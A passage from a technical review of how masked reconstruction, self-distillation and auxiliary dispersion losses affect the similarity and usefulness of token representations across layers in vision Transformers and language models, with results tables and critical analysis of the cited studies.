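| PASCAL VOC detection | 42.9 → 44.0 | 52.6 → 54.3 | 59.7 → 69.1 | 58.9 → 68.9 |
| Copydays | 84.1 → 83.7 | 87.6 → 87.1 | 89.7 → 90.6 | 88.7 → 88.3 |
| DAVIS tracking | 60.1 → 59.3 | 61.8 → 55.5 | 62.9 → 63.1 | 62.2 → 62.6 |
| Patch effective rank, % of patches | 69.1 → 62.9 | 70.6 → 62.4 | 66.4 → 58.8 | 63.9 → 54.6 |

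Adding iBOT improved classification, segmentation and detection at every model size. The gains were by far the largest for segmentation and detection in the two larger models. Tasks that depend on finding one particular thing, rather than recognizing its category, improved less or got worse. The largest loss was 6.3 points, for ViT-B on tracking.

The effective rank of the patch tokens fell with masked prediction at every model size, including those where segmentation improved by eight or nine points. This rank should rise if masked prediction makes tokens more varied. Weng and colleagues computed the entropy-based effective rank for each image and divided it by the number of patches. With 196 patches, their results correspond to drops in rank of 12 to 18, for example from 138 to 122 in ViT-B. All the networks remained far from rank one.

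The drop does not necessarily mean that the differences between tokens shrank, because Weng and colleagues did not subtract the mean token. Suppose the differences among 196 tokens have 195 singular values of 1, and the common mean adds one perpendicular direction with a singular value of 30. The effective rank is then 143. If only the mean grows, until its singular value is 50, the effective rank falls to 110 even though the differences between tokens have not changed.

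The comparison also changes two things at once, because turning on iBOT both adds the patch loss and hides patches from the student. The student must then match the teacher's output for the whole image from incomplete crops, which could affect the tokens even without the patch loss. Training DINO with hidden patches but no patch loss would separate the two effects, but Weng and colleagues did not do this.

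Differences between model sizes are harder to interpret than differences within a size. The two larger networks used stronger regularisation, and ViT-H used smaller batches and scored below ViT-L in classification. Each configuration was trained only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### Matching patches and recovering their appearance

Weng and colleagues used two tests that need no labels to find out what kind of local information changed. In the appearance test, a linear decoder uses a patch's frozen token to predict properties of the patch, such as its average colour, edge directions, texture and the main components of its pixels. They trained the decoder on 10,000 images and tested it on another 10,000.

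The matching test enlarges a crop covering about a tenth of a photograph and compares the crop's tokens with those of the whole photograph by cosine similarity. The score is the share of the crop's patches whose best match lies in the region the crop came from.

| Effect of adding iBOT, last layer | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy, percentage points | −11.8 | −16.9 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
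| Recoverable appearance | Largely unchanged | Largely unchanged | Lower | Lower |

In the two smaller models, matching got much worse, although the decoder recovered the patches' appearance about as well as before. In the larger models, matching improved, but all six groups of appearance properties became harder to recover in the last layer. The loss of edges and texture was especially large in ViT-H.

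The smaller models' matching accuracy peaked early and then declined, while DINO alone mostly improved or held steady. This resembles the late decline in segmentation performance that Dai and colleagues found in sixteen methods. In Weng and colleagues' example images, when ViT-B was trained with iBOT, patches across a whole building or mountain became similar to a chosen patch, whereas with DINO alone the windows or cliffs remained distinct. Such smoothing within an object can improve segmentation because all of the object's patches need the same label.

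### Why the measures disagree

Appearance can remain recoverable when matching fails. For example, two windows on the same wall might have the tokens (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), where the second coordinate encodes brightness. Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, but a linear decoder can rescale the second coordinate to recover the brightness exactly. If enlarging the crop changes the first window's token to (10, −0.05), its best match is the wrong window. The appearance test avoids this problem because it never compares two views.

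Conversely, if two dogs have the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both views, the dogs can be matched perfectly between views, but the tokens may contain nothing about their fur colour. Effective rank doesn't measure how well tokens support matching or describe colour, because it counts directions regardless of what they encode or whether they stay the same between views.

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports high raw cosine similarity between tokens at most layers of three vision Transformers and corrects for it by subtracting each image's mean token. The corrected vectors sum to zero, so if they are equally long, their average pairwise cosine is always −1/(n − 1) for n tokens, or about −0.005 for 196 patches, whatever they encode. The corrected average can differ from this value only if some tokens lie farther from the mean than others.

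### A test with Gram anchoring

Weng and colleagues then tried Gram anchoring, an added loss that keeps the cosine similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint. They used it for the last 40 epochs of training the iBOT models. The first anchor was either an earlier checkpoint of the same model or a checkpoint of a DINO model trained without iBOT. In both cases, they replaced the anchor with the model's current teacher every ten epochs.

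For ViT-B, the results were:

| Model | Matching accuracy, last layer | DAVIS tracking |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | About 42% | 61.8 |
| DINO with iBOT | 24.8% | 55.5 |
| The same, anchored to its own checkpoint | 30.1% | 57.6 |
| The same, anchored to DINO | 40.8% | 61.4 |

The DINO anchor restored nearly all the lost matching accuracy, although it was used for only ten epochs. Appearance recovery changed little. The smaller model probably still contained the information needed for matching, but its tokens were arranged so that cosine similarity no longer revealed it.

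In ViT-L, anchoring to DINO made appearance easier to recover from the last layer, though it remained harder to recover than in DINO without iBOT. This anchoring also lowered matching accuracy but improved tracking. Anchoring to the model's own checkpoint helped segmentation and detection but hurt tracking. The DINO anchor raised the effective rank at both model sizes but improved matching accuracy only in ViT-B, so raising the rank is not enough to make patches easier to match.

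### What pixel and latent targets preserve

The iBOT experiments tested latent reconstruction, so their results may not apply to models that predict pixels. Weng and colleagues also ran the appearance test on published ViT-B MAE and SimMIM networks, and could easily recover average colour and the main pixel components even from deep layers. These networks had different training budgets, so the comparison only roughly indicates what pixel reconstruction preserves.

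Pixel reconstruction should preserve some details that latent reconstruction can lose. Suppose each patch shows part of an object with stripes that continue into the next patch. Retaining the stripes lowers the pixel reconstruction loss because they help the network predict the hidden patch. In latent reconstruction, if the teacher's representation of that patch includes the object but not the stripes, the student can predict it perfectly without retaining them. Since the teacher follows the student, both can gradually drop the stripes without raising the loss. Neither objective does much to preserve detail that doesn't help predict other patches.

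The iBOT models prevent all targets from becoming identical by balancing how often the teacher uses each category across the hidden patches in a batch. But this balancing does not compare patches within an image, so all the patches of one object, or even of one photograph, could share a target as long as other photographs had different ones.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, compared the two targets more directly. They trained ViT-S on 100 ImageNet categories with the same predictor and hidden patches, though the optimiser settings differed and only the latent version used a slowly updated teacher. A linear classifier on the frozen network then gave these accuracies:

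| Shape of the hidden area | Pixel target | Latent target |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered patches | 55.1% | 40.8% |
| Horizontal strips, one patch high | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| Four blocks | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| Two blocks | 59.1% | 65.3% |

Pixel targets worked better when the hidden patches were close to visible ones, and latent targets when the hidden areas were large blocks. Across eight mask shapes, accuracy varied by 25 points with latent targets and 7 with pixel targets.

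Xie and Alanwar argue that this happens because a latent model can change its own targets. If a hidden patch has visible neighbours, the network can learn simple features that are easy to predict by interpolating between those neighbours, and its teacher will produce equally simple targets. To test this, they took the teacher from a model already trained with block masks and kept it fixed. Accuracy with the fixed targets was 67.3% for scattered patches and 68.8% for blocks, compared with 42.1% and 61.2% when the teacher kept changing.

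Xie and Alanwar also trained a linear decoder to recover a small version of each patch from its token. In the latent models, masks that hid more large-scale content generally led to better classification but less recoverable pixel detail. With strip masks, the decoder's squared error was about 3.5 times as large for the latent model as for the pixel model, although this latent model preserved unusually little detail compared with others trained with shallow masks. They did not measure token similarity, so their results show that the choice of target affects what tokens encode, but not whether it makes tokens more alike.

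### Tokens that differ by position

Pixel and latent models both tend to encode where each patch is. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) examined the main directions of variation among patch tokens in eight vision Transformers. All six trained with masked prediction, including MAE, I-JEPA and iBOT, had leading directions that separated left from right and top from bottom. The other two, DINO and DeiT3 (which was trained with labels), did not.

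To identify such directions automatically, they compared photographs with artificial noise images. For each direction and position, let p be the share of photographs in which the token has a positive component along the direction, and q the same share for noise images. The score is

s = 2 · [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [ √(p² + (1 − p)²) + √(q² + (1 − q)²) ]

The score is 1 if the component always has the same sign at that position, whatever the image shows. Every masked model had at least two directions above 0.75, and the other two models had none. This threshold is fairly low, because a direction whose sign is random in both kinds of image scores 0.71. Stronger evidence is that the highest-scoring directions in the masked models followed the left–right and top–bottom axes. Their scores were high at every layer in MAE, and rose again towards the last layer in the other masked models.

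Encoding position makes tokens distinct, but it can make objects harder to tell apart. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues suppressed the high-scoring directions, then used an existing method to separate the main object from its background by token similarity, without further training. On one set of photographs, the suppression raised the overlap with the correct region from 66.1% to 78.1% for CAPI, a latent reconstruction model, and from 71.1% to 72.1% for MAE. DINO reached 74.3% without it. When the task was to assign categories to patches on ADE20K, the gains were below one point for every model. Nearest-neighbour classification of the original ADE20K tokens gave an mIoU of 11.9 for MAE, 21.2 for DINO and 27.7 for iBOT.

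## What masked reconstruction does to the last layers

A reconstruction loss is applied to a network's output, so its effects should be strongest in the last layers. These layers also follow the most rounds of attention, which can make tokens alike. To see which effect is stronger, researchers tracked what tokens encode from layer to layer, first in language models and later in image models. They also removed or reset the late layers to test whether they were worth keeping.

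### Losing and regaining the identity of a word

An influential early study compared three training objectives. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same six-layer Transformer on the same text to predict the next word, to predict masked words as BERT does, or to translate. They then measured how much a token's vector reveals about the word at its position:

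I(word; cluster) = H(word) − H(word | cluster)

This is the mutual information used earlier in the NMI score, here between words and clusters of vectors. Voita and colleagues collected vectors for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, then used k-means to sort each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters. The vectors would identify the words perfectly if every cluster contained only one word. If all the tokens of a sentence had the same vector, a cluster would reveal little more than which words tend to occur in similar sentences.

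Information about the input word fell from layer to layer in the next-word model, as one would expect when the output is a different word. It fell less sharply in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The test text contained no masks, so the model's input included the word.

A second test used positions where a random word had replaced the correct one. In deeper layers, the vectors contained less information about the word in the input and more about the correct word. The top layers therefore predict the word that belongs at the position rather than simply restoring the input word. In ordinary text, the two are usually the same.

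Voita and colleagues concluded that a token's vector loses some information about its own word as it takes in context, and that later layers recover this information with the help of other tokens. This loss may be smaller than it looks, because k-means groups vectors by distance and can miss a word's identity if context changes the vectors much more than identity does. Some of the information may have remained in the middle layers as small differences between vectors, which the top layers then enlarged.

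### Copying visible words and predicting hidden ones

The recovery seems to support the belief that reconstruction makes tokens distinct again before the output, but BERT's training combines reconstruction with copying. It selects 15% of the words as targets, replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with random words, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. At the unchanged positions, the model only has to copy its input.

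Copying a visible word is nearly always right when the word fits its context. Suppose the context gives the word a probability of 1% and the vocabulary has 30,000 entries. Unchanged and random words are equally common among the visible targets, so the odds that this word is unchanged are 0.01 to 1/30,000, or 300 to 1. The input also doesn't mark which visible words are targets, so the model has to be ready to copy all of them.

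Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, separated copying from prediction. They trained 24-layer models with 40% of the words as targets and measured word identity again for four versions of the training recipe. The last column gives each version's average fine-tuning score on five language tasks.

| Targets | Recovery of word identity in the last layers | Average score |
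|---|---|---|
| Masked words only | No | 89.0 |
| The same, plus 5% unchanged words | Yes | 88.9 |
| 35% masked words, 5% random words | No | 88.8 |
| BERT's mixture | Yes | 88.8 |

The first two versions differ only in the unchanged words, so the recovery comes from copying visible words rather than predicting hidden ones. With random words, information about the input fell even faster than with masks alone, presumably because the visible word was almost never the right answer at the positions where predictions were scored.

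The recovery hardly affected the scores. Adding unchanged words slightly lowered four of the five scores and raised the fifth, film-review sentiment, by half a point. Wettig and colleagues trained each version only once, so they could not tell how much of these differences was due to chance. Fine-tuning also changes the whole network, so it can make word identity easier to read again. The recovery could matter more when the network stays frozen.

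In the version with masks only, the loss does not directly constrain the final vectors of visible words, and those vectors kept losing information about their own words. Meng and colleagues similarly found that the vectors of real words occupy fewer dimensions than those of a mixture of real words and masks.

Theory also distinguishes copying from predicting. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) analyses a linear model that compresses its input to a single number. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the input coordinates and r is the direction that the model keeps, the two objectives reward different quantities:

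copying the full input: rᵀ Σ r

predicting hidden coordinates: rᵀ (Σ − diag Σ) r, times a constant that depends on the masking rate

Removing the diagonal of Σ removes each coordinate's variance and leaves only its covariances with the others. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and a third is independent noise with variance 4. A model that copies keeps the third coordinate, because its variance of 4 exceeds the 1.9 along the direction that the first two share, while a model that predicts keeps the shared direction, because the noise doesn't help predict anything.

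If the coordinates belong to different tokens, masked prediction favours what the tokens have in common, while copying also preserves what is unique to each. The analysis doesn't cover deep Transformers, but it gives reason to expect hiding more of the input won't by itself make visible tokens more distinct.

A model can learn good features even when it reconstructs the text poorly. When Wettig and colleagues masked 80% of the words instead of 15%, perplexity rose from 17.7 to 1,141, which means the model could barely guess the missing words. But accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell only from 84.2% to 80.8%. A network with random initial weights reached 61.5% after the same fine-tuning.

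Newer masked language models may differ from BERT in which layers have the most similar tokens. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in a corrupted sequence. It reports that models trained this way from the start have high similarity between tokens in the early layers and considerable redundancy between those layers. BERT's pattern of forgetting and recovery should therefore not be generalized to all masked training.

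### Image models whose late layers seem worth keeping

Two studies of image models, from 2022 and 2023, reached nearly opposite conclusions about late layers. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compared SimMIM, which reconstructs pixels, with a network trained on labels and one trained by contrastive learning. It measured how much the attention maps of heads in the same layer differ. In SimMIM the heads stayed diverse at every depth, while in the other two networks the differences almost disappeared in the last three layers.

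To find out whether this matters, they removed late layers from a SwinV2-B, a vision Transformer that computes attention within windows and merges patches between its four stages. They then fine-tuned the rest to estimate human poses and to estimate depth from a single photograph. When the network had learned from labels, removing two to eight layers improved pose estimation and left depth estimation about the same. Removing layers brought no such benefit when the network had learned with SimMIM.

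SimMIM's layers were also very similar to one another, with CKA values of 0.9 to 1 between layers, compared with 0.5 to 1 for the network trained on labels. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues cut the third stage from 18 layers to nine and filled these with weights picked at random from the original 18. SimMIM's pose score fell from 75.5 to 75.2, while that of the network trained on labels fell from 75.8 to 74.9. Depth estimation got worse in both. SimMIM's late layers thus seem to function similarly to earlier ones, which may be why removing them doesn't help.

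Diverse heads do not guarantee distinct tokens. Suppose one head averages the left half of an image for every token, and another averages the right half. Their attention maps don't overlap, yet each head gives all tokens the same output. So SimMIM's heads can be diverse even though, as Park and colleagues found, its tokens become less varied in the last few layers. Diversity also didn't ensure better segmentation. On ADE20K, SimMIM reached an mIoU of 49.3, compared with 50.9 for the network trained on labels, although SimMIM was better at detecting objects in COCO photographs.

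### Image models that improve when their last blocks start afresh

In *Masked Image Residual Learning for Scaling Deeper Vision Transformers*, Huang, Fu and Bors (2023) found that late blocks trained by reconstruction can be a worse starting point for fine-tuning than random weights. They trained a 12-block ViT-S as an MAE encoder, reset its last blocks to random weights, and fine-tuned the network for ImageNet classification. Resetting a few blocks improved accuracy, but resetting too many reduced it. They report the same problem in BEiT, which predicts learned codes for the hidden patches.

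Leaving the late blocks out of pretraining had a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues pretrained only the first nine blocks and added three randomly initialized ones before fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 81.7%. Pretraining only four blocks worked about as well as pretraining all twelve, with roughly a third of the compute.

Their remedy, MIRL, gives the deep blocks a different target. In the simplest version, one decoder receives the output of the first half of the encoder and another receives the output of the second half. The first predicts the hidden patches, and the second predicts the error that remains:

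L = (1/|M|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ − r̂ᵢ‖², summed over the hidden patches i in M

Here x̂ᵢ is the prediction from the shallow half and r̂ᵢ is the correction from the deep half. If a pixel has the value 10 and the shallow half predicts 7, the deep half should supply 3. The loss depends only on the sum of the two outputs, so how much each half contributes is learned during training. Adding a loss term that pushed the shallow half to predict the whole image didn't help.

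In the control, every decoder had to reconstruct the hidden patches by itself. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for encoders of the same width after 300 epochs of pretraining and then fine-tuning.

| Encoder blocks | Separate decoders | Residual reconstruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83.2% | 83.5% | 0.3 |
| 24 | 84.1% | 84.7% | 0.6 |
| 48 | 84.5% | 85.3% | 0.8 |

Predicting the residual helps more in deeper networks, as expected if the method solves a problem of deep networks. But part of the total gain comes from the extra decoders. An ordinary 12-block MAE scored 82.6% after equally long pretraining. Adding separate decoders raised accuracy by 0.6 points, and predicting the residual added another 0.3.

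MIRL's decoders can also attend to the outputs of earlier encoder segments, which complicates the comparison. Without this access, MIRL's accuracy was 84.5% with 24 blocks and 85.0% with 48. If the control also lacked this access, the residual target accounts for only 0.4 and 0.5 points at these depths.

Testing whether the deep blocks learned anything useful gives more direct evidence. In the control, resetting these blocks did not lower accuracy, so Huang and colleagues attribute the control's improvement with depth to its larger number of shallow blocks. With MIRL, pretraining all 12 blocks of ViT-S gave 82.3% accuracy, slightly better than the 82.0% reached when the last three were left random. In the ordinary MAE, pretrained deep blocks were worse than untrained ones.

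None of these experiments measured token similarity. Huang and colleagues describe the problem as an optimisation failure. They found larger gradients with MIRL than with MAE in four late blocks of a 24-block encoder. Tokens in the ordinary MAE may have been distinct, but arranged in a way that was a poor starting point for learning to classify.

### Why the two studies disagree

Huang and colleagues note that their result contradicts earlier work, including that of Xie and colleagues. The experiments differed in several ways:

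| | Xie and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction method | SimMIM | MAE |
| Encoder input | Visible patches and mask tokens | Visible patches only |
| Output stage | One linear layer | Small Transformer decoder |
| Network | SwinV2-B, with attention in windows | ViT-S, with attention across the image |
| Treatment of late layers | Removed | Reset to random weights |
| Task after fine-tuning | Pose and depth | Image classification |

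The results may not conflict, because removing a layer is different from resetting it. A reset block still adds capacity that fine-tuning can use. If a block trained by reconstruction is worse than a reset block but better than no block, resetting it would improve performance even though removing it would reduce performance.

The tasks could also explain the difference. Pose and depth depend on edges, shapes and positions, which also help predict pixels. Late layers that specialise in reconstruction may therefore suit these tasks but be a poor starting point for telling a terrier from a spaniel.

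The design of the output stage is a less convincing explanation on its own. SimMIM's last encoder layers have to act as its decoder, which should make them less useful than MAE's, but SimMIM's late layers were the ones worth keeping.

Mask tokens might matter more. SimMIM's late layers have to predict what belongs in the hidden positions, while those in MAE's encoder only prepare visible patches for the decoder. Attention also seems to develop differently in the two models. Xie and colleagues found that many of SimMIM's heads attend to nearby patches at all depths, whereas *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) measured average distances of about 80 to 120 pixels across all heads and layers of a 12-layer MAE encoder. Perfectly even attention over an image 224 pixels wide would give about 117. The distance alone does not prove that MAE's attention is even, since a token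 could attend to a few relevant patches far away.

To settle the question, one could train the same network with both methods, then remove and reset its late layers before fine-tuning it on both kinds of task.

### The best features often lie in the middle

In *MIM-Refiner*, Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2025) tested the features from every block of published masked image models with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar labelled images. In the larger models, accuracy peaked in the middle of the encoder and then declined.

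Alkin and colleagues measured how classification accuracy and reconstruction loss changed at each block of MAE's ViT-H encoder. Early blocks improved both. Middle blocks greatly improved classification but barely changed reconstruction. In late blocks, reconstruction improved quickly and classification got worse. They concluded that the small decoder can't reconstruct the image alone, so the last encoder blocks take over part of the reconstruction.

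The decline also appeared in larger models that predict learned features rather than pixels, including data2vec 2.0 and dBOT. A linear segmentation test on MAE's patches showed the same pattern as the tests on vectors for whole images.

Pixel reconstruction does not always cause a late decline, because the effect depends on model size. In the 12-layer MAE encoder studied in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, images of different classes began to form separate clusters around layers 9 and 10, and the separation kept improving after that.

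*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites evidence that intermediate layers of modern language models often transfer better to other tasks than the final ones. Most of those models learn by predicting the next word, so the pattern isn't unique to reconstruction. The last layers of a network probably adapt to whatever output its training requires.

MIM-Refiner trains an existing masked model for another 20 to 30 epochs with a contrastive loss. It attaches small output networks to all blocks in roughly the last third of the encoder, and each of them minimises

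Lᵢ = −log [ exp(nᵢ·zᵢ/τ) / ( exp(nᵢ·zᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ·zᵢ/τ) ) ], with j running over the other images in the batch

The vector zᵢ represents image i, nᵢ is its nearest neighbour among recently processed images, and τ is a constant. Training with this loss moves each image's vector closer to its neighbour and further from the rest. The table gives scores before and after this training.

| Model | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Accuracy with one labelled image per class | ADE20K, linear test, mIoU | ImageNet accuracy after full fine-tuning |
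|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-L | 60.6 → 81.5 | 14.3 → 57.8 | 33.6 → 37.3 | 85.7 → 85.6 |
| MAE, ViT-H | 58.1 → 82.3 | 7.2 → 59.5 | 35.5 → 39.4 | 86.7 → 86.9 |
| data2vec 2.0, ViT-L | 51.8 → 81.0 | 24.1 → 61.7 | 38.8 → 41.0 | 86.6 → 86.7 |
| data2vec 2.0, ViT-H | 48.0 → 82.3 | 21.6 → 64.2 | 42.4 → 43.7 | 86.6 → 86.8 |

The gains are very large when the classifier uses frozen features, moderate for segmentation, and close to zero when labels are plentiful and the whole network is fine-tuned. After fine-tuning for object detection on COCO, the refined models scored 0.1 to 0.5 points lower than the unrefined ones.

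Most of the improvement comes from the contrastive loss. For data2vec 2.0 with ViT-H, a single output network on the last block raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 48.0% to 80.7%, and using twelve blocks added 1.6 points. Alkin and colleagues also tried deleting the last blocks or resetting them so that they initially passed their input on unchanged, but had little success. This is another reason not to generalise from Huang and colleagues' result for ViT-S.

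### Deeper decoders and larger hidden areas

If features get worse in the last encoder blocks because the decoder is too small, a larger decoder should help. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 32-block MAE encoders. In the original 32-block MAE, the best features for classification, depth and segmentation appeared as early as block 20.

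Deepening the decoder from 8 to 32 blocks raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8% and the segmentation score on ADE20K from 35.8 to 40.4. Also widening this deep decoder gave poor results. Yang and colleagues suggest that an overly powerful decoder can take over work that the encoder should do.

Other experiments gave less reason to enlarge the decoder. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, decoder depth made little difference, and *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports high accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, even with a one-layer decoder. Both results come from fine-tuned encoders, whereas Yang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen. Decoder size may not fully explain the decline in the last layers, since Alkin and colleagues also found one in CrossMAE, an MAE variant with a deeper decoder.

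Changing the mask helped about as much as changing the decoder. With the original eight-block decoder, hiding 2×2 squares of patches instead of single patches raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by 19 points and segmentation by 6. Larger gaps leave less to copy from neighbouring patches. But 8×8 gaps made the content unpredictable and gave poor results.

Yang and colleagues combined both changes with extra class tokens, which represent the whole image rather than a patch. When trained on the same two billion images, the ordinary MAE scored 37.2 on ADE20K and the modified version, Pixio, scored 46.8. A Pixio model with 631 million parameters, distilled from a larger one, scored 50.2 with a linear classifier, about the same as the 50.3 scored by DINOv3, which has 841 million parameters. Pixel reconstruction can thus produce strong final features for a dense task, but the loss alone doesn't ensure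 them.

### Distinct tokens can still be hard to use

Whether tokens are distinct and whether the final layer's features are useful are separate questions. Suppose each patch token has two coordinates, one for the type of animal and one for the texture of its fur. Two patches of a dog are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and two patches of a cat are (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). All four are distinct, but the first dog patch is at distance 2 from a cat patch and at distance 10 from the other dog patch, so a nearest-neighbour classifier gives it the wrong label. A linear classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes no mistakes.

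Reconstruction gives a network a reason to keep the texture, and the texture makes the tokens differ. If late layers enlarge such details relative to the category, nearest-neighbour accuracy should suffer most, linear classification less, and fine-tuning hardly at all. The ViT-L results that Alkin and colleagues report for MAE and iBOT follow this order:

| ImageNet accuracy | MAE | iBOT |
|---|---|---|
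| Nearest neighbour, last block | 60.6% | 78.0% |
| Linear classifier | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 84.8% |

The comparison is rough because the linear classifier could also use the three blocks before the last, and because the models differ in more than how they arrange their features. Still, MAE evidently retains information that helps classification, even though distances between its final vectors don't reflect it well.

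A poor result in image classification doesn't show that patch tokens have merged, because features that work well for whole images may be worse for patches. Before refinement, the data2vec 2.0 ViT-L scored 26 points lower than iBOT in nearest-neighbour accuracy but higher in the linear segmentation test, 38.8 to 35.6. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of class tokens from one to four raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1% with only minor gains on dense tasks.

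The reverse inference also fails. Alkin and colleagues improved segmentation with a contrastive loss, which Park and colleagues had associated with more similar tokens. Alkin and colleagues measured how well the features worked but not how similar the patches within an image were, so it is unknown whether the tokens became more alike during this refinement.

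## Losses added to keep tokens apart during training

An auxiliary loss, a term added to the main training loss, can directly penalise similarity between tokens, which reconstruction affects only indirectly. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced such losses for vision Transformers in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*. They attributed unstable training to patch vectors becoming very similar in deep networks, and reported that rewarding diversity stabilised training and let them train wider and deeper models. *The Principle of Diversity* (2022) describes a contrastive form of these losses and one based on mixing patches. Researchers have since tried related losses in language models and in image models with up to seven billion parameters.

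### Dispersion loss

Liu and colleagues, who found that tokens are more alike in small language models than in large ones, designed a loss that widens the angles between the tokens of a text. If θᵢⱼ is the angle between tokens i and j, the loss is

L_disp = log Σ exp(−θᵢⱼ / (πτ)), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

L = L_word + λ · L_disp

L_word is the usual next-word loss, λ sets the strength of the added term, and τ controls how much harder that term pushes on close pairs than on distant ones. With the default τ of 1, the term pushes at most 2.7 times as hard on the closest possible pair as on an opposite pair, so it acts on nearly all pairs alike. Liu and colleagues apply it at every layer.

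Dividing the sum by the number of pairs changes the loss only by a constant and makes its values easier to read. With τ at 1, the loss is 0 if all tokens point the same way and −0.5 if they are all at right angles, which is about the lowest value possible for a long text. If half the tokens point one way and half the opposite way, the loss is −0.38. This arrangement achieves three quarters of the possible reduction even though it has rank one. The loss is therefore much better at preventing tokens from all pointing in one direction than at preventing rank collapse in general.

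Liu and colleagues also tried three alternatives:

- Decorrelation penalises the squared covariances between different coordinates.
- Repulsion replaces the angle with the squared distance between tokens, and adds a penalty on vector length so that the vectors don't simply grow.
- Orthogonalisation penalises (½ − θᵢⱼ/π)² for pairs closer than 90 degrees and ignores the rest.

They continued training four existing models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, about 1,500 update steps, with three random seeds per method. They also tested two further controls that might reduce similarity. One added noise to the input word vectors, and the other periodically reset them. The table gives the average score on ten language tests.

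| Method | GPT2 | GPT2-medium | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.35 | 37.80 | 44.11 | 53.18 |
| Next-word loss only | 34.95 | 38.55 | 45.93 | 54.57 |
| Noise in word vectors | 35.15 | 38.16 | 46.17 | 53.78 |
| Resetting word vectors | 35.36 | 38.13 | 46.79 | 53.89 |
| Decorrelation | 35.41 | 38.81 | 46.62 | 55.01 |
| Repulsion | 35.42 | 38.61 | 46.23 | 46.22 |
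| Orthogonalisation | 35.42 | 38.74 | 46.80 | 55.04 |
| Dispersion | 35.61 | 39.35 | 47.45 | 55.68 |

Dispersion scored highest for every model, 0.7 to 1.5 points above the next-word loss alone, and added 3 to 5% to computing time. In GPT2 it also visibly spread out the cosine similarities, which ordinary training left almost unchanged. Repulsion badly damaged the largest model. Liu and colleagues explain that its two parts are hard to balance: if the repulsion term dominates, the vectors grow without limit, and if the length penalty dominates, they collapse.

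They then trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the dispersion loss. The average rose from 34.84 to 36.01, a gain of 1.17 points. Six scores went up and four went down:

| Test | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 37.8 | 45.2 | +7.4 |
| PIQA | 64.5 | 68.5 | +4.0 |
| LAMBADA | 24.0 | 27.5 | +3.5 |
| MedMCQA | 26.5 | 29.5 | +3.0 |
| ARC, challenge | 22.0 | 24.5 | +2.5 |
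| MMLU | 24.6 | 24.9 | +0.3 |
| ARC, easy | 41.5 | 40.0 | −1.5 |
| ANLI | 34.0 | 32.0 | −2.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 15.5 | 13.5 | −2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.0 | 54.5 | −3.5 |

Most of the gain comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. The other nine tests improved by an average of 0.5 points. Several scores, such as about 25% on MMLU, are close to chance. Scores on eight of the ten tests are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each test used only 200 questions. That would give each score a standard error of roughly three points. With one run per method, the pretraining result is encouraging but weak evidence.

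### Whether wider angles cause the better scores

The controls cast some doubt on whether dispersion improves scores by moving tokens further apart. In GPT2, resetting the word vectors did nearly as well as dispersion, with no statistically significant difference. In Qwen3-0.6B, adding noise raised the TruthfulQA score from 44.3 to 49.4, and dispersion raised it to 49.8. Noise and resetting might also make tokens less alike, but Liu and colleagues did not report token similarity for these controls. In the two other models, both controls scored below ordinary training, so disturbing the word vectors is not enough to explain dispersion's advantage there.

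If wider angles caused the gains, changing the strength of the loss, λ, should clearly change the score. In GPT2, raising λ a hundredfold barely changed the average score, which was 35.36 with λ at 0.01, 35.61 at 0.1, 35.37 at 0.5 and 35.29 at 1. Liu and colleagues made the best setting their default, and chose it using the same ten tests on which they report the gains. The six other combinations of λ and τ that they tried averaged 35.34. Using that average would reduce the gain over ordinary training from 0.66 to 0.39 points.

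Applying the loss only to the second half of GPT2, where the tokens are most alike, worked better than applying it only to the first half, which they regard as further support for their explanation. The differences were small, for example 0.3 points on LAMBADA and 0.6 on TruthfulQA. The late-layer loss also has an advantage unrelated to token similarity. Its gradient reaches the early layers too, so it can adjust the whole network, while the early-layer loss has no direct effect on the layers above it.

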